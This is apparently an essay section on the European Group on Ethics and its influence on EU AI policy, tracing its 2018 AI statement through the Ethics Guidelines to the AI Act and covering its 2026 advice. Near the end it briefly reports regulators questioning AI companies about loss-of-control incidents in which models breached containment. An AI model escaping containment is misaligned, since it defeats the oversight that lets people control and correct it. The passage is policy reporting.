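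One unusually specific Opinion and eight interviews with insiders are too little evidence to judge the group's whole record. The evidence on openness is more direct, since nobody disputes that the hearings were closed. From 2005 to 2024, every Opinion had to have a public round table, which addressed part of that complaint. The group looks more effective by Capurro's standard, since an Opinion that midwives and national councils read, and that a member defended on television, had prompted some public reflection even though EU lawmakers ignored it.

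### Too much influence or too little

The objections about legitimacy and effect are in tension, because an Opinion that changes nothing has not taken a decision away from elected politicians. The remedies also conflict, since making the advice binding would increase its effect but worsen the problem of legitimacy.

An Opinion can make a policy easier to accept even if it doesn't change the law. An earlier study, *Ethical EU law?* (Busby, Hervey and Mohr, 2008), found the group "significantly influential" in bolstering acceptance of new technologies. Littoz-Monnet worries about this kind of influence, which would not show up in a search of legislative databases.

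Dated documents would help show what happened in a given case. Suppose governments disagreed on a point, the group took a side, and the next draft of the law adopted the group's position. If ministers or members of the Parliament then dropped the argument because the experts had settled it, the objection about legitimacy would hold. If the drafts before and after the Opinion were the same and no official relied on it, the objection about effect would hold. If officials had chosen their policy before they asked for advice, and quoted the group only when it agreed with them, they used the Opinion to justify that policy.

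By these tests, Opinion 19 had no visible effect on EU law. Opinion 11 had an effect, but the experts did not replace the Parliament and the Council, which still disputed the directive and voted on it. The nanomedicine Opinion most resembles political cover, since the Commission had stated its preference for existing regulation a year before Barroso consulted the group. To confirm that, a researcher would have to compare this Opinion with advice the Commission did not want.

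## From the 2018 statement on AI to the EU guidelines and the AI Act

The EGE's influence is easier to trace on AI than on cord blood or nanomedicine, because the EU published the main texts that came between the group's advice and the final law. The first is the group's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (9 March 2018). All fifteen members adopted it. The sole rapporteur was Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

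### The argument about autonomy

The EGE put the word "autonomous" in quotation marks when applying it to machines. In philosophy, autonomy is a person's capacity to choose the rules and goals they live by, and the group tied it to self-awareness and to acting on reasons and values. It concluded that only human beings are autonomous in this sense, so no machine, "however advanced and sophisticated", can have the moral standing of a person. The group also held that human dignity requires that people can intervene in decisions about their own lives, so it is wrong to manage them like objects or data. It argued that moral responsibility cannot pass to a machine, whether for answering for harm, paying for it or deserving blame.

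The claim about every possible machine also depends on the premise that no machine could ever become self-aware or have reasons of its own, which the EGE asserted without argument. The practical conclusion doesn't need that premise, since a legislature can hold makers and users liable whatever machines turn out to be. A harder problem is that someone can be held responsible without having any real control. The EGE asked whether people would become "crumple zones" in automated systems, there only to absorb liability. Its answer was meaningful human control, an idea it credited to the campaign group Article 36 and the debate on weapons, but it did not specify what "meaningful" requires.

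The statement lists nine principles: human dignity; autonomy; responsibility; justice, equity and solidarity; democracy; the rule of law and accountability; security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity; data protection and privacy; and sustainability. Some include specific demands, such as strict safety tests before release and clear rules on who pays for damage. The EGE did not rank the principles or explain what to do when they conflict.

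The group offered them as a first step towards a common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework. It feared that without one, developers would engage in "ethics shopping" by moving their work to places with lower standards. It asked the Commission to start a broad public debate that no industry or discipline would dominate, and to investigate whether existing law was enough. The group therefore did not present ethics as an alternative to legislation. The European Parliament had already called for a framework on robots.

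None of the statement's ten footnotes cites an earlier Opinion, so the evidence for continuity comes from who the members were and how they argued. Agius, a long-standing member, signed it, as did Prainsack. As in the Opinion on implants, the members started from dignity and the EU Charter, asked for precaution and worried about technology that lets some people dominate others. They also suggested considering two new rights, much as Lenoir had anticipated in 1998: a right to meaningful human contact, and a right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". These parallels show a consistent approach, but dignity and precaution are so common in European law that the members could have used them without consulting earlier Opinions.

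### The handover to the Expert Group on AI

On the day the statement appeared, the Commission invited applications for a new High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (Expert Group on AI). In a press release reprinted as Wired-Gov's *Artificial intelligence*, it announced that the group would write ethics guidelines "building on" the EGE's statement. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, said the statement "lays the groundwork for our reply". The Commission had therefore planned how to use the advice before the public had read it, whereas the Opinion on cord blood had come too late for the relevant directive.

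Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the Expert Group for the Commission. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she reports that an EGE representative attended the group's meetings and presented the statement at the first one, in June 2018. The statement was the experts' first theoretical input, and they kept working with it afterwards. In their "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" of April 2019 (AI Guidelines), they mention the EGE's nine principles and write that they build on that work.

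The statement also reached the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence through AI4People, a project chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who sat on the Expert Group. In 2018, AI4People compared six sets of AI principles, including the EGE's nine, and condensed them into five. Four are the standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The fifth, explicability, means that people should be able to understand how a system works and who is accountable for it. The Expert Group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published that December, contained the same five principles, as the Maltese news site The Shift News reported.

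The final version dropped beneficence, one of the most disputed points in the group, and kept four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these the experts derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists as:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
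- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

The structure of the EU guidelines is closer to AI4People's than to the EGE's. The EGE treated democracy as a separate principle, but the guidelines made it one topic under societal well-being, and solidarity no longer appears in the headings. Since AI4People also drew on the EGE, the EGE can claim some influence on the guidelines both directly and through AI4People. But AI4People had five other sources, and nobody can say how much of the result came from the EGE.

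### Four proposals on the way to the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act, its binding regulation on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The table traces four of the EGE's concerns through the AI Guidelines and the Act.

| Issue | EGE statement (2018) | AI Guidelines (2019) | AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Violates equality and freedom, as caste systems do | A "critical concern"; scoring must be fair, transparent and open to challenge | Article 5 bans scoring that leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment | Softened, then binding |
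| Knowing that one is dealing with a machine | Follows from dignity; the law should limit deception | Part of the transparency requirement | Article 50 obliges providers to make sure people are told, with exceptions | Binding |
| Human control of weapons | Humans must keep control and responsibility | Lethal autonomous weapons are a "critical concern" | Article 2 excludes systems used only for military purposes | Vanished |
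| Right not to be profiled or nudged | A possible new right | No new right; systems should let people make informed decisions | Article 5 bans manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | General right vanished; narrow ban binding |

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them accordingly. The EGE objected that such systems invent "different kinds of people" when people only differ in their properties. The Expert Group was milder, expressing concern about "citizen scoring in violation of fundamental rights", as quoted by the legal news site Legal Futures. That wording leaves room for scoring that does not violate those rights. Less than three months later, the same experts recommended a ban in their policy advice, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). Article 5 of the AI Act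 bans social scoring by companies as well as public authorities, but only where a score leads to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the setting in which the data arose.

The right to know changed least between the EGE's statement and the Act. The Expert Group wrote that people should always know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, according to Scottish Legal News' *European report raises ‘critical concerns’ over AI*. Article 50 of the Act makes exceptions where the answer is obvious to a reasonably observant person and for some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50's disclosure duties on 20 July 2026, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Use of Artificial Intelligence on the ERA Website* (2026). The EGE also proposed a right to meaningful human contact, which has no equivalent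 in the Act, so people who learn they are dealing with an AI have no general right to speak to a human instead.

The gap on weapons is weak evidence of the quality of the EGE's argument, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The EU had more freedom to regulate profiling and nudging, but it chose a much narrower rule. Article 5 applies only to techniques that seriously distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Much everyday profiling and persuasion remains lawful, subject to the Act's other rules and to data protection law.

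Similar wording does not prove influence. The EGE described the two new rights as part of an ongoing debate, and the idea of human control over weapons came from campaigners. Several countries were already experimenting with social scoring, so lawmakers had their own reasons to worry about it. Crediting the EGE with the ban on social scoring would require a draft, meeting minutes or a drafter's testimony that connects the two.

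There is better evidence for a more general influence. Recital 27 in the AI Act's preamble, which creates no duty by itself, cites the AI Guidelines and lists their seven requirements as non-binding principles. The Guidelines credit the EGE. The European Commission also stated, after the Expert Group had finished its work in 2020, that the seven requirements were guiding the coming legislation. Official texts therefore link the 2018 statement to the Act's preamble, whereas the influence of most of the EGE's Opinions on biotechnology is harder to trace. These texts support the claim that the EGE helped make fundamental rights the starting point for the EU's debate on AI ethics, but not that it shaped any particular article of the Act.

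### Academics, practitioners and red lines

Smuha describes the EGE's members as academics who specialised in the ethics of science and technology. The Expert Group had 52 members from 28 countries, including computer scientists, engineers, lawyers, trade unionists, consumer advocates and company representatives. She thinks this mixture was necessary because the task had changed. An ethicist can explain why human autonomy matters, but Smuha argues that deciding how developers should protect it takes people who build and use the systems, as well as people affected by them. She also thinks companies had to be included because they would apply the voluntary guidelines.

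The AI Guidelines go further than the EGE's statement by including a list of questions with which developers can check a system against each requirement. The experts had planned to try the list out on real cases first, but they had only nine months and could not. Organisations tested it in the second half of 2019, and the finished version appeared in July 2020. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft Guidelines during a six-week consultation. That was more outside comment than the Opinion on cord blood had received, but far short of the wide public deliberation the EGE had asked for.

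Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher on the Expert Group, drew the opposite lesson from its membership. In April 2019 he published an article in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel titled "Ethics washing made in Europe". Ethics washing is the use of voluntary principles to look responsible while delaying or avoiding binding rules. Metzinger had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote that industry representatives, and other members who wanted a more positive text, had insisted on removing the phrase. The red lines became "critical concerns", as Boing Boing also noted. The December 2018 draft already used the weaker term, and the members apparently could not agree even on how serious those concerns were, according to Inside Privacy's *EU working group publishes draft guidance on AI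 ethics*.

Smuha's reply to the general charge is that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics should not blame the experts for delivering them. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a pause on new ones. After commenters complained that the draft blurred law and ethics, a small legal team revised it, and the final text states that it is not meant to replace or deter regulation. In June 2019 the same experts urged lawmakers to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

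Later events support Smuha's view that the Guidelines were not a way to avoid regulation, since the EU passed a binding law that cites them. They don't settle whether the Guidelines delayed that law. It came five years after the Guidelines, but EU laws take a long time to pass, and within months of the Guidelines' publication von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI.

Metzinger's narrower complaint, that companies weakened the text, is harder to dismiss. Smuha says that no interest group could impose its views, because the members adopted the document by consensus, and that the worst disputes often did not divide them by interest group. Her examples are beneficence and whether to discuss the risks of machines with general, human-level intelligence, which the members argued about until the last hour of their last meeting. She does not give the red lines as an example. Consensus also makes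 it easier for companies to keep a strong sentence out of the text, even though it stops them from forcing one in.

Any member of the Expert Group could have refused to sign and written a dissent. None did, including Metzinger, who still thought the Guidelines were the best of their kind in the world. His objection appeared in a newspaper, whereas Virt's was printed with the EGE's Opinion on stem cell patents. A panel without companies might have kept the red lines, but the EGE's statement is weak evidence for this. The EGE's academics condemned social scoring more sharply than the Expert Group did, but still did not ask for a ban.

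### The EGE's advice on AI in 2026

The EGE returned to AI twice in the autumn of 2026. The first text, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, came out on 8 September and concerns systems that combine AI with devices that record or influence brain activity. Others had already written about the privacy of brain data, so the EGE concentrated on what it calls infrastructures: the devices, data, models, cloud services and business practices that together let a company collect and reuse that data. These systems could infer a person's undisclosed mental states, adapt to them and then influence what the person thinks. The group believes that protecting each person's data separately would not address this cycle.

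According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the EGE's recommendations include stronger protection for brain data and anything inferred from it, safeguards for people when others use those inferences in important decisions, and a review of how well existing EU law fits. These recommendations make the 2018 idea of a right not to be measured or nudged more specific, because the EGE now names a technology, the kind of data it needs and the laws to check. The EGE also admits that many neuro-AI capabilities are unevenly developed and wants rules proportionate to what exists and what is plausible.

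On 16 November the EGE and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, the Commission's panel of senior scientists, issued a joint statement on AI in general. The Commission called this an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), though the two groups had also produced joint advice on pandemics in 2020. They argue that traditional safeguards no longer suffice for AI. According to the abstract published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, they recommend that the EU should:

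- enforce the AI Act and related laws, and avoid weakening them;
- let low-risk uses advance quickly, but require stronger testing and human oversight where a system is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse;
- build the capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it;
- monitor systems continuously, report incidents and learn from near misses, in cooperation with other countries.

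The advisers made their first recommendation too late to influence the decision that mattered most to it. The Council had already given final approval to a simplification of the AI rules in June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). That amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July. The advisers can still affect how strictly the EU enforces the Act and whether it loosens the rules again.

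Human oversight also remains as unclear as it was in 2018. DG Humana, an American educational charity, asks whose agency the joint statement would protect. It imagines a housing clerk who has forty minutes to check a computer's ranking of two hundred applicants, or twelve seconds for each. She can move any name but cannot see how the system produced its reasons. Her position is close to the human crumple zone that the EGE described eight years earlier, and the applicants have even less control.

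A scientific panel set up under the AI Act has begun to provide some of the independent scrutiny that the advisers want, for the most capable models. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026 to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to systemic risks. That autumn it contributed questions to the office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

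Like the EGE, the panel only advises, but it advises an office that can demand answers from companies and fine them. The EGE has no such partner, though its remit is wider. The panel's first topics are evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The EGE can consider whether a public authority should let a machine rank housing applicants at all, even if the machine works perfectly.
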